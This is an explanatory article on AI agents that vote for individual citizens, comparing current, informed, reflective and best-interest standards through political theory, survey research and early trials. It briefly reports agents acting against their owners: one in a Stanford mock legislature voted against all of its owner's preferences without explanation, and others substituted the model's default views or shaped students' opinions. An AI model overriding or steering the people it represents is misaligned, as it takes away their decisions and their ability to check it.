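# Should a personal voting agent follow a citizen's current preferences or informed ones?

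## What is a personal voting agent, and whose judgment could it follow?

A personal voting agent is software, existing or proposed, that casts votes for one citizen. It first learns the citizen's political views from an interview, a questionnaire or a record of past behavior. When a bill or ballot measure comes up, it combines those views with information about the proposal to decide whether to vote yes, vote no or abstain. Writers also call these agents digital twins or AI representatives. Most recent versions run on a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because it can process both the text of a bill and a citizen's unstructured account of what they care about.

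The agent could cast the vote the citizen would cast today, or the one they would cast after learning more or thinking harder. These votes will sometimes differ. Political theorists have argued since the eighteenth century over a similar choice facing members of parliament.

### From a citizen's views to a vote

In *Augmented Democracy*, César Hidalgo answers questions about his idea, first proposed in 2018, for software that would read policy proposals on citizens' behalf. He argues that people don't have time to read hundreds of proposals, even when the sites for voting on them work. Madrid lets residents vote on how to spend public money, 30 million euros in the round he cites, yet only a few proposals there ever draw more than a few dozen votes. A Chilean site that puts Senate bills to the public has run for over a decade and collects a few thousand votes per bill.

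Users of Hidalgo's system would volunteer survey answers and, if they chose, data such as which newspapers they read and what they buy. An algorithm would use this data to predict how each user would vote on a bill. Users could correct wrong predictions, and the algorithm would learn from the corrections. They would choose their algorithm from an open marketplace and could switch at any time. Hidalgo wants the experiments to stay unofficial. The combined predictions would estimate how a bill would have fared among the public, and legislatures would be free to ignore the estimate. The system could also reproduce the present one, if every user's algorithm copied the vote of that user's member of Congress.

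Liat Lavi's *One Person, One Bot* (2025) makes a bolder proposal, in which every citizen would get an agent that learns its owner's views and votes on each bill. This would bring back a form of direct democracy. The owner would decide how much freedom the agent has. Lavi calls the model "speculative" and compares it to hiring a lawyer. The American Bar Association's model rules leave the objectives to the client and give the lawyer more say over the means. A citizen might likewise give an agent some ends and let it work out which bills serve them. Ends and means are harder to separate in politics, because one voter may want lower immigration for its own sake while another wants it only as a means to higher pay.

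Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and the writers Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders have also proposed AI proxies. All of these proposals differ from an AI politician. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) contrasts a single artificial representative, built to take everyone's views into account, with many agents that each represent one person.

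### What people have built so far

As of December 2026, no report describes a public election in which a personal voting agent cast a binding vote. Existing work includes studies on survey data, at least one classroom trial, and a few online platforms.

The survey work is the oldest. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo used data from Brazilian volunteers who had chosen between pairs of policies during the 2022 presidential election. The 67 policies came from the programs of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on some of the choices and tested them on the rest. The models predicted individual choices better than the rule that people on the left always pick Lula's policies and people on the right always pick Bolsonaro's. The doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) extends the work to political parties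 and to attacks on the agents, and presents the results as building blocks rather than a complete system.

Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* reports the results of the classroom trial at Stanford's business school. Thirty undergraduates voted on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing why the teachers were asking, then spent a class session explaining their views to an agent. The agents matched their owners' votes 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Two agents got all ten right. One of their owners had told the agent to ask the questions it expected her to find hardest, and the other had told the agent to argue back. Two cases are too few to show that these approaches work. The agents also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026, so the 62% result doesn't show how well the best current systems could do. When the class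 later put the agents into a mock legislature where students could watch but not intervene, one agent voted against every one of its owner's preferences and gave no clear reason.

Habermolt is a public website on which agents debate for their users. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, counted 159 agents and 140 debates by May 2026. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and joins debates on a schedule the user sets. In each debate, it writes an opinion on the user's behalf and ranks possible consensus statements, which is in effect a vote. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone resembled one another more than opinions they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic (an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649, where 1 would mean identical). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase.

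Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's own leanings filled in where it lacked knowledge of the user. A model default is the position a language model takes on a policy when it has no voter to represent, and an agent that knows too little about its owner may well fall back on it. The evidence is suggestive at best, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and people who agree will also sound alike.

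Voting agents meet less resistance in online organizations that already count votes in software. Event Horizon, a project within the blockchain organization Arbitrum, has made an unusually blunt case for agents that copy their users' choices. It argues that a thousand agents that match a thousand users 95% of the time would be better than ten humans voting for themselves. It sees "no inherent virtue in human action itself" so long as the model does what the person would have done.

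### Burke and the electors of Bristol

Edmund Burke and Henry Cruger won Bristol's two seats in the House of Commons in 1774. Cruger told the voters that their instructions on how to vote in Parliament ought to bind him. Burke disagreed in his speech of thanks on November 3, published as *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. He granted that constituents' wishes should have "great weight" but declined to take orders. "Your Representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgement," he told them, and he said that a member who gave up that judgment to please them would be betraying them.

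In the terms that grew out of this dispute, Cruger offered to be Bristol's delegate and Burke its trustee. A delegate votes as the people they represent would vote now, while a trustee votes by their own judgment of what serves those people. The strictest form of delegation is the imperative mandate, under which voters' instructions bind the representative. Burke called such mandates unknown to English law, and several modern constitutions also reject them. France's declares any imperative mandate void, and Germany's frees members of the Bundestag from orders and instructions.

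Burke had two arguments for letting representatives use their own judgment, and they apply differently to software. One was that laws should come out of discussion, while instructions settle the answer before the discussion starts, on the word of people who may be three hundred miles away. A personal voting agent can read the bill and the whole debate, so on the day of the vote it may know much more than its owner, which was Burke's reason for independence. But the agent can also pass on what it has read within seconds, so distance is no longer a reason to vote without asking, and the only reason left is that the owner is busy.

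Burke also argued that Parliament should serve the whole nation rather than rival interests, so a member for Bristol had to set aside what suited Bristol when it hurt everyone else. This argument mostly doesn't apply to an agent with one owner, because the agent has no constituency whose competing interests it must reconcile. Its only duty to the country comes from its owner's concern for the country, which many voters do have.

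Voters can remove a representative who gets it wrong. Burke acted on his principle, over Irish trade among other things, and by 1780 he had annoyed Bristol's voters so much that he withdrew from the election there. A voting agent doesn't stand for election, but its owner can correct, retrain or delete it without waiting six years, as Bristol's voters had to. The owner first has to notice what it did, though. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, their July 2026 account of running Habermolt, Low and Duys found that getting people to come back and check on their agents was at least as hard as representing them.

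Low and Duys also take seriously the worry that learning what someone would prefer is far from having a mandate to act for them. This problem didn't arise in the eighteenth-century dispute, because Bristol's instructions were orders that people had actually given. An agent that votes based on a prediction of its owner's preferences is following an order the owner might have given but didn't, and it is not clear that this makes it a delegate.

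Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book *The Concept of Representation* is still the standard philosophical treatment, thought the dispute between the delegate and trustee views had lasted so long because both sides were partly right. Someone who only relays orders is a messenger or a tool, and it seems odd to say that a tool represents anybody. But someone who regularly does the opposite of what people want doesn't represent them either. On Pitkin's account, representation seems to require both independent judgment and responsiveness. These sometimes conflict, and then the representative owes the people represented an explanation. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies the two terms to language models that either mirror what people say they want or judge what would serve them best.

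### Four standards behind two names

Delegate and trustee are the ends of a wide range of standards an agent could follow. A delegate follows the citizen's current preference, the choice the citizen would make today with the knowledge they have. A trustee in the strict sense follows the best-interests standard and votes for whatever it judges will make the citizen's life go best, even if the citizen would choose differently. Doing so against the citizen's wishes is paternalism, which means overriding a person's choice for their own good.

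But an agent might also claim to follow the citizen while making choices the citizen would not say they want. A citizen's informed preference is the choice they would make with the same values but accurate knowledge of the relevant facts. Their reflective preference is the choice they would make after also examining, and perhaps revising, those values. Both depend on idealization, the step from a person's actual preferences to those they would have under specified better conditions. The citizen may therefore be surprised by what the agent says they would want.

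People who write about these systems tend to treat informed and reflective preferences as the same thing. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), a proposal for software that votes on behalf of investors, discusses future agents that would go beyond mirroring people's current preferences and make the choices they would make if they were "more informed, rational, or experienced". The idea comes from a 2004 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Learning that a company faked its emissions figures corrects an investor's beliefs without changing their values, but experience may change the values too. An investor who stops caring about dividends after thirty years of annual meetings has somewhat different values, and it isn't clear that their younger self would want an agent to vote according to them.

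A Swiss-American plan more clearly uses informed preferences as its standard. Hans Gersbach, an economist at ETH Zurich, and his colleague César Martinelli propose digital twins that learn a citizen's political views and ethical values, add extensive factual information, and vote in a non-binding first round. The citizens then see the result, debate it, and cast the real votes. Martinelli told Swissinfo, in *Digital citizens could shake up democracy in Switzerland and beyond*, that the twins' round is the "counterpart of an informed survey". Comparing the two rounds might reveal what political scientists call an information effect, the difference between the preferences people report and estimates of what they would prefer if they knew more.

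The Stanford class shows how easily a project can drift from one standard to another. The class wanted an agent that votes as the student would after carefully reading the proposal, but it tested the agent by comparing its votes with the student's answers to a survey the week before. If a student had skimmed the survey, an agent that met the aim perfectly could have lost marks.

### Ana and the tariff

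Ana, a hypothetical voter, supports a national ballot measure to raise tariffs (taxes on imported goods) because she believes it will raise wages in her town.

Suppose she is wrong. Ana keeps the books at a factory that competes with imports, and the tariff would make her job safer. But most people in the town work for firms that buy imported parts, and the tariff would cut pay at those firms by more than it raised pay at the factory, so local wages would fall overall. Ana doesn't know this, and she means it when she says she votes for the town and not for herself.

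| Standard | Ana's vote | What the agent would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Current preference | Yes | Ana's opinion of the measure today |
| Informed preference | No | Her reasons and how much each one weighs with her; the tariff's real effect on local wages |
| Reflective preference | Yes or no | The same, plus how her values would change if she examined them, and what counts as examining them |
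| Best interests | Yes | What the tariff would do to her job, her shopping bills and the rest of her life; what makes a life go well |

The agent doesn't need to know any economics to follow Ana's current preference. If she has told it that she is for the measure, it votes yes. This is harder for measures she has never mentioned, because the agent has to predict her preference.

Ana's informed vote is "no" only because wages are her sole reason for supporting the tariff. If she also thought a country should make its own steel whatever the cost, she might still vote yes after being corrected about wages. An agent that knew about her concern for wages but not about steel would then get her vote wrong. It could also get her vote wrong if it understood her reasons but misjudged the tariff's effects. Ana is well placed to catch a mistake about her reasons, but she would have to study the tariff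 to catch a mistake about its effects, and if she had time for that she could cast the vote herself.

Reflective preference has no single entry in the table because the story doesn't determine what Ana would conclude on reflection. She might talk to families elsewhere who would pay more for imported goods, and decide that her town has no special claim on her vote. Or she might decide that a factory gives a town something that average pay doesn't measure. The agent can't work out which from trade economics. Someone has to choose what kind of reflection counts, such as a week alone with briefing papers or a month of arguing with neighbors, and then guess what Ana would conclude from it.

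An agent that pursues Ana's best interests votes yes, as she would, but only by coincidence. Ana supports the tariff because she wants to raise the town's wages, which it will in fact lower, while the agent supports it because it protects her job, which she never meant to vote on. If the factory lost its import competitors tomorrow, her job would no longer depend on the tariff and the agent might well switch to no, while Ana would still say yes. So Ana could not tell which standard her agent follows from a long run of matching votes. She would have to look at cases where the standards call for different votes, and at the reasons the agent gives for its votes in those cases.

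## Why copy a citizen's current preferences, and are there always preferences to copy?

The simplest reason for an agent to copy its owner's preferences is that the vote belongs to the owner. Ana may be wrong about what the tariff will do to wages, but she can vote without proving that she understands economics. If she supports the tariff and her agent votes no because it has better information, it takes away her power to make a decision that the law leaves to her. Even if she found out later and thanked the agent, it would still have overruled her.

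Copying also counts each person's view as it stands. An election gives Ana and a trade economist one vote each, even though the economist knows more. Agents that corrected their owners' mistakes would change many of Ana's votes but few of the economist's, so the people who know least would lose the most control over their ballots.

Citizens can also check whether a copy of their preferences is accurate. Ana can look up how her agent voted on the tariff and compare that with how she would have voted. If it often gets her vote wrong, she can correct it or switch to another. She can't check an agent that claims to vote as she would if she were fully informed, because she has never been fully informed. A company selling such an agent could dismiss every complaint by telling her she would agree if she knew more.

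### Voting for people who aren't there

Representative democracy exists because people can't all take part in every decision, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy*, but an agent could take part in every one on a person's behalf. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) simulated what that might do for people who often miss votes. Twenty simulated voters, fourteen in a majority group and six in a minority, chose among five options in each of fifty rounds. Most of the voting rules tested track who has been getting their way and give people who keep losing more influence in later rounds.

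Absences disrupt this bookkeeping. Under one rule, a voter who stays home is treated the same as one who lost, so their weight grows while they are away and they return with more influence than people who voted every time. Shah and colleagues gave each absent voter a software delegate that had learned from the voter's past choices how much they cared about things like cost and feasibility. With the delegates voting, losing streaks and inequality of influence came close to their levels under full turnout. Both measures stayed fairly steady until voters missed more than half the rounds, when the delegates began to run short of past votes to learn from.

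This result favors copying, but the researchers created both the voters and the delegates. Each simulated voter had a fixed set of priorities plus a little random noise, so the delegates always had stable preferences to learn.

### What counts as a faithful copy?

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind have given the most careful definition so far of what it means for an agent to represent someone. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), an agent represents Ana if the group's decision is as good for everyone involved as the one it would have reached with Ana there herself. The agent doesn't have to be a clone that would say what Ana would say in every situation. The researchers find that standard too strict, because much of how a person talks makes no difference to what a group decides, and also too weak as a test, because small differences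 in what an agent says can grow over several rounds of discussion.

In slightly simplified notation, they measure the failure of representation as

$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\; L\big(E[Q(\omega)\mid \pi^*,\tau],\; E[Q(\omega)\mid \tilde{\pi},\tau]\big)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is how the real people behave, and $\tilde{\pi}$ is how the group behaves when agents stand in for some or all of them. $\tau$ is the decision procedure, such as a majority vote, $\omega$ is the outcome, and $Q$ scores that outcome for each participant. $E$ averages over chance, and $L$ measures the gap between the two averages. The maximum is the largest gap across all the procedures and scores under consideration. A perfect representative has a gap of zero.

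This works well for a committee and less well for a national election. Suppose the tariff passes by 200,000 votes and Ana's agent votes no by mistake. The tariff still passes, so the agent counts as representing her perfectly in that election, as would an agent that voted at random. The maximum fixes this only if the list of procedures includes one where Ana's vote could change the result, such as a committee on which she breaks ties.

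Something similar happened in the team's own experiment. Groups of three to five people in the UK wrote opinions on a political question, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, each person wrote a critique of the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained language models to write the critiques, but not the opinions, in people's place. Another language model compared the final statements. When the researchers replaced one person's critique, the weakest model scored only 13 points below the ceiling, apparently because the mediator tends to disregard a critique that is out of line with the rest. When they replaced the whole group's critiques, the gap grew to 30 points.

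Stand-ins trained on earlier participants' critiques did much better than untrained ones. When the trained stand-ins took part, people's predicted agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all. But a model made these predictions, and Jarrett and colleagues say the real test of a representative is whether the humans endorse it. They built theirs to simulate group decisions and don't propose that it replace people in real ones.

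A high match rate for individuals can also hide a bad result for the group. In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) studied software that predicts the votes participants didn't cast on online consultation platforms. In their illustration, a model gets 75% of the missing votes right but lowers support for a popular proposal from 80% to 40%, which can happen when its mistakes are concentrated on that proposal. They then tested real models on four consultations with about 90,000 participants and a million votes. Models with similar accuracy differed a lot in how well they preserved the pattern of agreement and disagreement. So a designer would want to check both whether each agent votes like its owner and whether the totals are accurate.

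Both checks compare the agent's vote with what its owner would have done. This assumes the owner would have made a definite choice, an assumption political scientists have debated for sixty years.

### Thirteen people out of twenty

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse analyzed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, usually two years apart, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Converse guessed from voting records in Congress that the figure for politicians would be about 90%.

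People do change their minds, so this alone doesn't show that their opinions were empty. But Converse had three rounds of interviews, and people's first-round answers predicted their third-round answers as well as their second-round answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second-round answers should have predicted better. He concluded that some people had a firm view and the rest were answering more or less at random. He later called these random answers "non-attitudes". If everyone falls into one of these two groups, thirteen in twenty is what you would see when 30% of people have a firm view and 70% are flipping coins, since half of the coin-flippers land on the same side twice.

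The model fit almost perfectly on the question of whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power. It fit other questions less well, and Converse thought a small third group had really changed their minds on those.

Party loyalty was far more stable than any policy view, and people who had brought up a subject without prompting gave much steadier answers about it. Converse didn't conclude that most people have no political opinions at all. He called the people with real opinions on a subject its "issue public" and found that different subjects had different publics. None of the eight he mapped included a clear majority of voters, and the smallest included less than a fifth.

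Ana has a view on tariffs, but she may have none on groundwater permits or the licensing of hearing-aid sellers. If Converse was even roughly right, an agent that votes on hundreds of bills a year will mostly vote on subjects where its owner has no preference to copy.

### Opinions as samples

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes a teacher who told an interviewer in May 1987 that the country faced an educational crisis and that government should spend more. A month later the same teacher wanted spending cut because government had grown too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher seems to have had at least two opinions rather than none, and each interview brought up a different one.

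Zaller and Feldman think most people are like this on most issues. In their theory, people hold a mix of considerations, or reasons to favor one side or the other, and many of these conflict. When asked a question, a person recalls a few considerations, more likely those they've thought about recently, and answers according to their average. To test this, interviewers asked people what went through their minds as they answered. Between 36% and 48% showed some sign of conflict, depending on the issue. When interviewers instead had people stop and think before answering, about three-quarters did.

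A hypothetical voter, Tom, has ten thoughts about rent control, six in favor and four against. Each time someone asks his view, three of these thoughts come to mind at random and he goes with the majority. He supports rent control 67% of the time, and if asked twice, he gives the same answer only 56% of the time. An agent that knew all ten thoughts and always voted yes would match him 67% of the time, and no agent could do better without knowing which three he would think of. An agent that copied his method, drawing three of the ten thoughts at random, would match him only 56% of the time.

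So the agent that votes the way Tom usually leans matches him better, even though it behaves less like him. He would probably want it to ignore his off days, but an agent that does so is already treating his opinions as steadier than they are.

The wording and order of questions also affect people's answers. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman cite, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States. When interviewers first asked another group whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, which most people favored, 73% were then willing to let the communist reporters in. Neither figure is clearly the public's current preference. An agent that interviews its owner also has to ask its questions in some order, and it may then cast votes for years based on the answers.

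A longer interview may not solve this. Zaller and Feldman predicted that people who stopped to think before answering would give more reliable answers, but their data didn't bear this out. That was one prediction in a fairly small survey, with some coding errors in the answers of the people who stopped to think, so a good interviewer might still help.

Drawing on findings like these, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that the setting in which people decide shapes their preferences, so no method simply records them. They accept using AI to show a public what it might agree on, as a guide for further argument, but warn against making the results binding. Their subject is the will of a whole people, which is harder to determine than one person's view of a tariff. Still, the teacher's case suggests that one person's preferences present some of the same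 difficulty.

### The defense of stable attitudes

Other researchers blame unstable answers on the survey questions. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that nearly everyone has a stable underlying attitude but that vague questions measure it badly, much as a cheap bathroom scale can give two different readings when your weight hasn't changed.

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, tested this by averaging each person's answers to many questions on one broad subject, such as government's role in the economy. Averaging tends to cancel out random errors and keep the real attitude behind the answers. The averages were much more stable than single answers, and adding questions made them more stable still, until they were nearly as stable as party loyalty.

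People's views on some single issues also look settled. Guenther's *Excess Media Volatility* describes work by Kustov, Laaker and Reller, who used nine datasets that follow the same people over time and found that their views on immigration barely changed, even through major economic and political shocks. Zaller later wrote that his theory had overlooked some kinds of voters whose attitudes are harder to shape, including Converse's issue publics.

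If the defenders are right, a vote that Ana casts on a tired evening is a noisy measure of what she really thinks, and an agent that has talked with her for hours might represent her better than her ballot does. That favors copying, but it also makes comparing the agent's vote with her ballot a weaker test of fidelity, because when the two differ, the error could be in the ballot.

The averages also describe broad subjects, while legislatures vote on particular bills. Twenty questions about the economy may show that Tom leans left, but they won't show whether he wants a rent cap that exempts new buildings. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan divide people's stated views into a part that is predictable from the person's other opinions, a part that is peculiar to that person but stable, and a part that changes from one interview to the next. An agent could work out the predictable part from a short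 questionnaire, but it would have to ask about the peculiar part issue by issue. It can't learn anything from the part that keeps changing, whether the cause is a bad question or an undecided voter.

### What does a 62% match measure?

In the Stanford class trial, agents matched their owners' earlier votes 62% of the time. The software kept a file of what each student said during training and gave it to the agent to read before voting, without retraining the underlying model.

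Free Systems calls the result "hardly impressive", which is fair if the students would have given the same answers again. But they took the survey only once, so we don't know how consistent their answers were. The agents did nearly as well as the students would have if the students were as changeable as Converse's respondents, who took the same side about 65% of the time, but badly if the students were as steady as his congressmen. The students were probably steadier than his respondents, because their survey came only a week before the test while Converse's interviews were two years apart, but that is a guess.

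The training session may also have changed some students' minds, since it came after the survey. An agent that learned a student's new opinion would have been right about her current preference but wrong according to the survey. Giving the students the same ten proposals again after the session would have helped to separate these cases, ideally with a comparison group that took the survey twice without talking to an agent.

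The comparison with 50% is also generous to the agents, because that is the score for flipping a coin. An agent that knew nothing about its owner and always voted with the class majority would score at least 50%, and probably more.

The two perfect scores are a little more encouraging. Free Systems puts the odds of getting them by flipping coins at about 1 in 4,600, though with thirty agents they are closer to 1 in 2,500. A better comparison is with thirty agents that each had a 62% chance of getting any one vote right, where two or more would get perfect scores about one time in forty. So some agents were probably better than others at predicting their owners' votes, or some owners were easier to predict.

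Free Systems puts only part of the blame on the agents, because on many issues, it reports, "we were not sure what we thought." Sometimes the AI wrote down a principle that felt right once a student saw it, and at other times it seemed to be thinking for them. It can be hard for the student to tell which has happened. One student's agent told him that he wanted transparency rather than restrictions, which he had never said, and he agreed at once. He may already have held this view, or he may have adopted a good suggestion.

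### Agents that write from their notes

On Habermolt, agents wrote more similar opinions when they worked from general notes than when they had interviewed the user on the topic. An agent joins a debate on its own only when it judges that its notes contain enough about the user's views, so the opinions written from notes were supposed to be the easy cases.

Across 772 opinions, Low and colleagues found that agents with longer user profiles gave opinions slightly more similar to the others in the same debate, with a correlation of +0.15, where 0 would mean no relationship. If longer profiles made agents more faithful to individuals, their opinions should have stood out more. Low and colleagues acknowledge, however, that people who write long profiles may simply be more alike. Agents that users ran on their own systems, probably with a wider range of language models, produced equally similar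 opinions, so the similarity doesn't seem to come from a single model.

Agents should probably interview people about each topic, but the interviews may not explain all of the difference in similarity. Users chose which debates to be interviewed for, and they presumably chose subjects they cared about. Converse would have expected them to have more definite opinions on those subjects even before the interview. Habermolt could test how much the interviews matter by interviewing users on randomly chosen topics, including ones that don't interest them.

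### Voting where there is no view

Suppose a bill on groundwater permits comes up and Ana has never thought about groundwater. Her agent could abstain, which seems the most honest way to copy someone with no opinion. But agents that did this would abstain on a great many bills, and decisions would return to the minority who follow each subject. Some people would welcome that, but it isn't what supporters of voting agents have promised. Each agent would also still have to decide how firm an opinion must be to count.

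The agent could ask her. She would probably answer, as most people do, but her answer would depend partly on how the agent described the bill. It could vote with her party or her general leanings, but that treats an average of her opinions as a position on groundwater. It could also read the bill, work out its effects, and vote according to what she cares about. That might well be the best choice, but it follows the informed standard instead of copying her current preferences. If the agent does none of these and just produces an answer, that answer may well be the language model's default.

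All of these take judgment, including the decision to abstain. The arguments for copying are also much weaker here, because Ana hasn't made a decision for the agent to respect, she has no view for it to count equally with other people's, and there is no vote of hers to check the agent's vote against. Her agent can be an ordinary delegate on tariffs, but on groundwater it has to act somewhat like a trustee, even if its makers designed it only to copy. Ana won't be able to tell the two kinds of vote apart unless the agent records which ones are based on something she said.

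## How much do votes change when people know more?

If Ana would support the tariff whatever she learned about it, her agent could follow both her current and her informed preferences. The two conflict only when knowing more would change someone's vote, so anyone designing an agent would want to know how often that happens.

Some researchers use surveys to estimate how people would answer if they knew more. These estimates suggest that full knowledge would change the probability that a typical person holds a given view by ten to thirteen percentage points, and the share of the whole public that holds it by about half as much. Other researchers inform people and see whether they change their minds. Their results range from almost no change after an information campaign to shifts of thirty points after a weekend of discussion.

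### Simulating a better-informed voter

Researchers try to estimate what each person would think if they had the same background but scored better on a political quiz. They don't just count the opinions of people who pass, because those people come disproportionately from certain groups and may want different things from everyone else.

They start with a survey that records people's views on a policy or candidate, their demographic details and their answers to a quiz. An American quiz might ask who the Speaker of the House is or which party controls the Senate. The researchers then fit a logistic regression, a formula that turns these details into a probability:

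$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,+\,b\,k_i\,+\,c\cdot x_i)}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that person $i$ supports the policy, $k_i$ is their quiz score, and $x_i$ lists their other details, such as age, income and party. A computer chooses $a$, $b$ and $c$ (a separate $c$ for each detail) to fit people's answers as closely as possible. The number $b$ describes how support changes with knowledge among people whose other details are the same.

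Next, the researchers raise everyone's quiz score to the maximum, $K$, leave the other details alone and recalculate the probabilities. The average of the new probabilities is the estimated support in a fully informed public. Subtracting actual support gives the information effect:

$$\text{information effect} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(K)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

where $n$ is the number of people and $y_i$ is 1 for a person who really does support the policy and 0 for one who doesn't.

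In an example with invented numbers, the sum in the exponent starts at 0.3, gains 0.6 for working in a factory and 0.3 for living in a small town, and loses up to 1.0 in proportion to the quiz score. Ana gets both increases and loses 0.4 because she answered four of ten questions correctly. Her total is 0.8, which the formula converts to a 69% chance of supporting the tariff. With a perfect score, her total would be 0.2 and her chance would be 55%.

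This method compares Ana with better-informed people who resemble her. As *The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) points out, it doesn't assume that everyone would agree with the best-informed people if they knew as much. How well it makes the comparison depends on the formula. The version above gives knowledge the same effect on everybody, but many researchers add terms that let the effect differ between groups. With those terms, if well-informed factory workers turned out to like tariffs as much as badly informed ones, Ana's estimate might hardly move.

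### Shifts that partly cancel out

In *Uninformed votes* (1996), the political scientist Larry Bartels applied a version of this method to the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He measured knowledge using interviewers' ratings of how well informed each person seemed. On average, a voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what it would have been with full information.

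Many of these differences canceled each other out. Democrats still did almost two points better, and incumbents almost five points better, than they would have with fully informed voters, but the same candidate would have won each time.

Bartels reports in *How smart is the American voter?* that individual voters' actual choices fell about halfway between their fully informed choices and a coin flip. That would make sense if Converse was right that many people answer political questions more or less at random, because knowledge would then give people firm opinions where they had none, as well as correcting mistaken ones.

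Scott Althaus's *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003) examined opinions on policies rather than candidates. It found an average shift of 12.8 points for individuals and 6.5 points for the public as a whole, so again about half of the individual change canceled out. Individual shifts were largest on taxes and spending (15.7 points), but they were also large on abortion (14.6), where one might expect opinions to depend mostly on values. The simulated informed public was less conservative than the real one on the environment and equal rights, and more conservative about how much government should do. On questions about how government should work, correcting for information changed which side had the most support nearly half the time.

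Althaus also found larger shifts among people who were poor, lived in rural areas or hadn't finished high school, so a correcting agent would change their votes most often.

When a country has more parties, voters' knowledge can change an election in more ways. Ahlstrom-Vij describes simulations of six Canadian and six Swedish elections. Informed voters would probably have changed the result of one Canadian election and two Swedish ones. In a Danish study of two elections, more knowledge would not have changed which coalition took power in either, but doubling voters' knowledge would have almost doubled support for the Conservatives in one of them.

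### Remain, Leave and four quiz questions

Ahlstrom-Vij, who proposes settling elections by estimates like these, tried the method on Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. In 2017, the British Election Study had asked 2,194 people how they voted and tested their political knowledge with six questions. He dropped two questions as too easy and fitted his main model to the 1,467 people with complete answers. Among them, 49.4% had voted Remain, compared with 48.1% in the referendum.

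When he raised everyone's knowledge to the maximum, estimated support for Remain rose to 54.5%. He then changed which details the model held fixed:

| What the model holds fixed | Estimated informed support for Remain | Rise from 49.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic details, party and union membership | 54.5% | 5.1 points |
| Demographic details only | 55.7% | 6.3 points |
| Demographic details, party, union membership and authoritarian attitudes | 51.9% | 2.5 points |

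The vote shifts toward Remain in all three models, which Ahlstrom-Vij takes as a sign that the result is robust. The size of the shift is much less robust, because adding one variable to the main model halves it. That variable is based on questions about whether young people respect traditional British values, whether some crimes deserve the death penalty, and whether lawbreakers should get stiffer sentences.

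Ahlstrom-Vij prefers to leave these attitudes out of the main model. He argues that how much a person learns early in their political life affects whether they ever develop an authoritarian disposition, so holding that disposition fixed would hide some of the effect of knowledge. But an informed preference keeps a person's values fixed, and most people who favor the death penalty would probably call that view a value. On this definition, the 2.5-point estimate seems more accurate. The larger estimates may include some changes that belong to reflective preference, because they let values change along with knowledge.

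The choice could have mattered. Adding 2.5 points to Remain's actual share would have given it 50.6%, a very narrow win, while adding 5.1 would have given it a comfortable one. These estimates are rough because the survey sample didn't perfectly match the electorate.

The main model also gives knowledge the same effect on every voter, so it moves everyone toward Remain. A retired farmer who voted Leave to get Britain out of European fishing and farming rules might have become surer of that vote after reading more about those rules, but this kind of model can't show that. "Fully informed" here means answering four quiz questions correctly.

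Turnout might change too. When Ahlstrom-Vij included people who didn't vote, Remain's share stayed at about 55% and the proportion voting rose from 87% to 93%. *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* (2019), which simulates elections with a different econometric method, mentions earlier work in which knowing more about the candidates also made people less likely to abstain.

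### A weekend in Dallas

Unlike simulations, deliberative polls show people changing their minds. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed them to find out what a random sample of the public would think after learning about an issue and discussing it in good conditions.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known recent example, America in One Room. The event brought 526 registered voters from around the United States to a Dallas hotel for a long weekend in September 2019. They received briefing materials that experts with opposing views had checked. They discussed the materials in moderated groups of about 13 and put questions to panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Before and after the event, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 in confidential questionnaires. A control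 group of 844 people answered much the same questions but did not attend.

Some opinions changed substantially. Before the weekend, 65% of Republicans wanted to reduce the number of refugees allowed to settle in the country, and afterward 34% did. Republican support for DACA, a program that protects people brought into the country illegally as children, rose from 36% to 61%. Democrats' opinions changed too, though they often had less room to move in the same direction. Their opposition to cutting refugee numbers rose from 58% to 75%.

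Participants' views changed less on other subjects. Republicans already opposed a Green New Deal (a plan for large public investments in infrastructure and renewable energy) and opposed it slightly more after the weekend, while Democrats' views barely changed. Participants moved to the left overall but to the right on the economy. The control group's views hardly changed.

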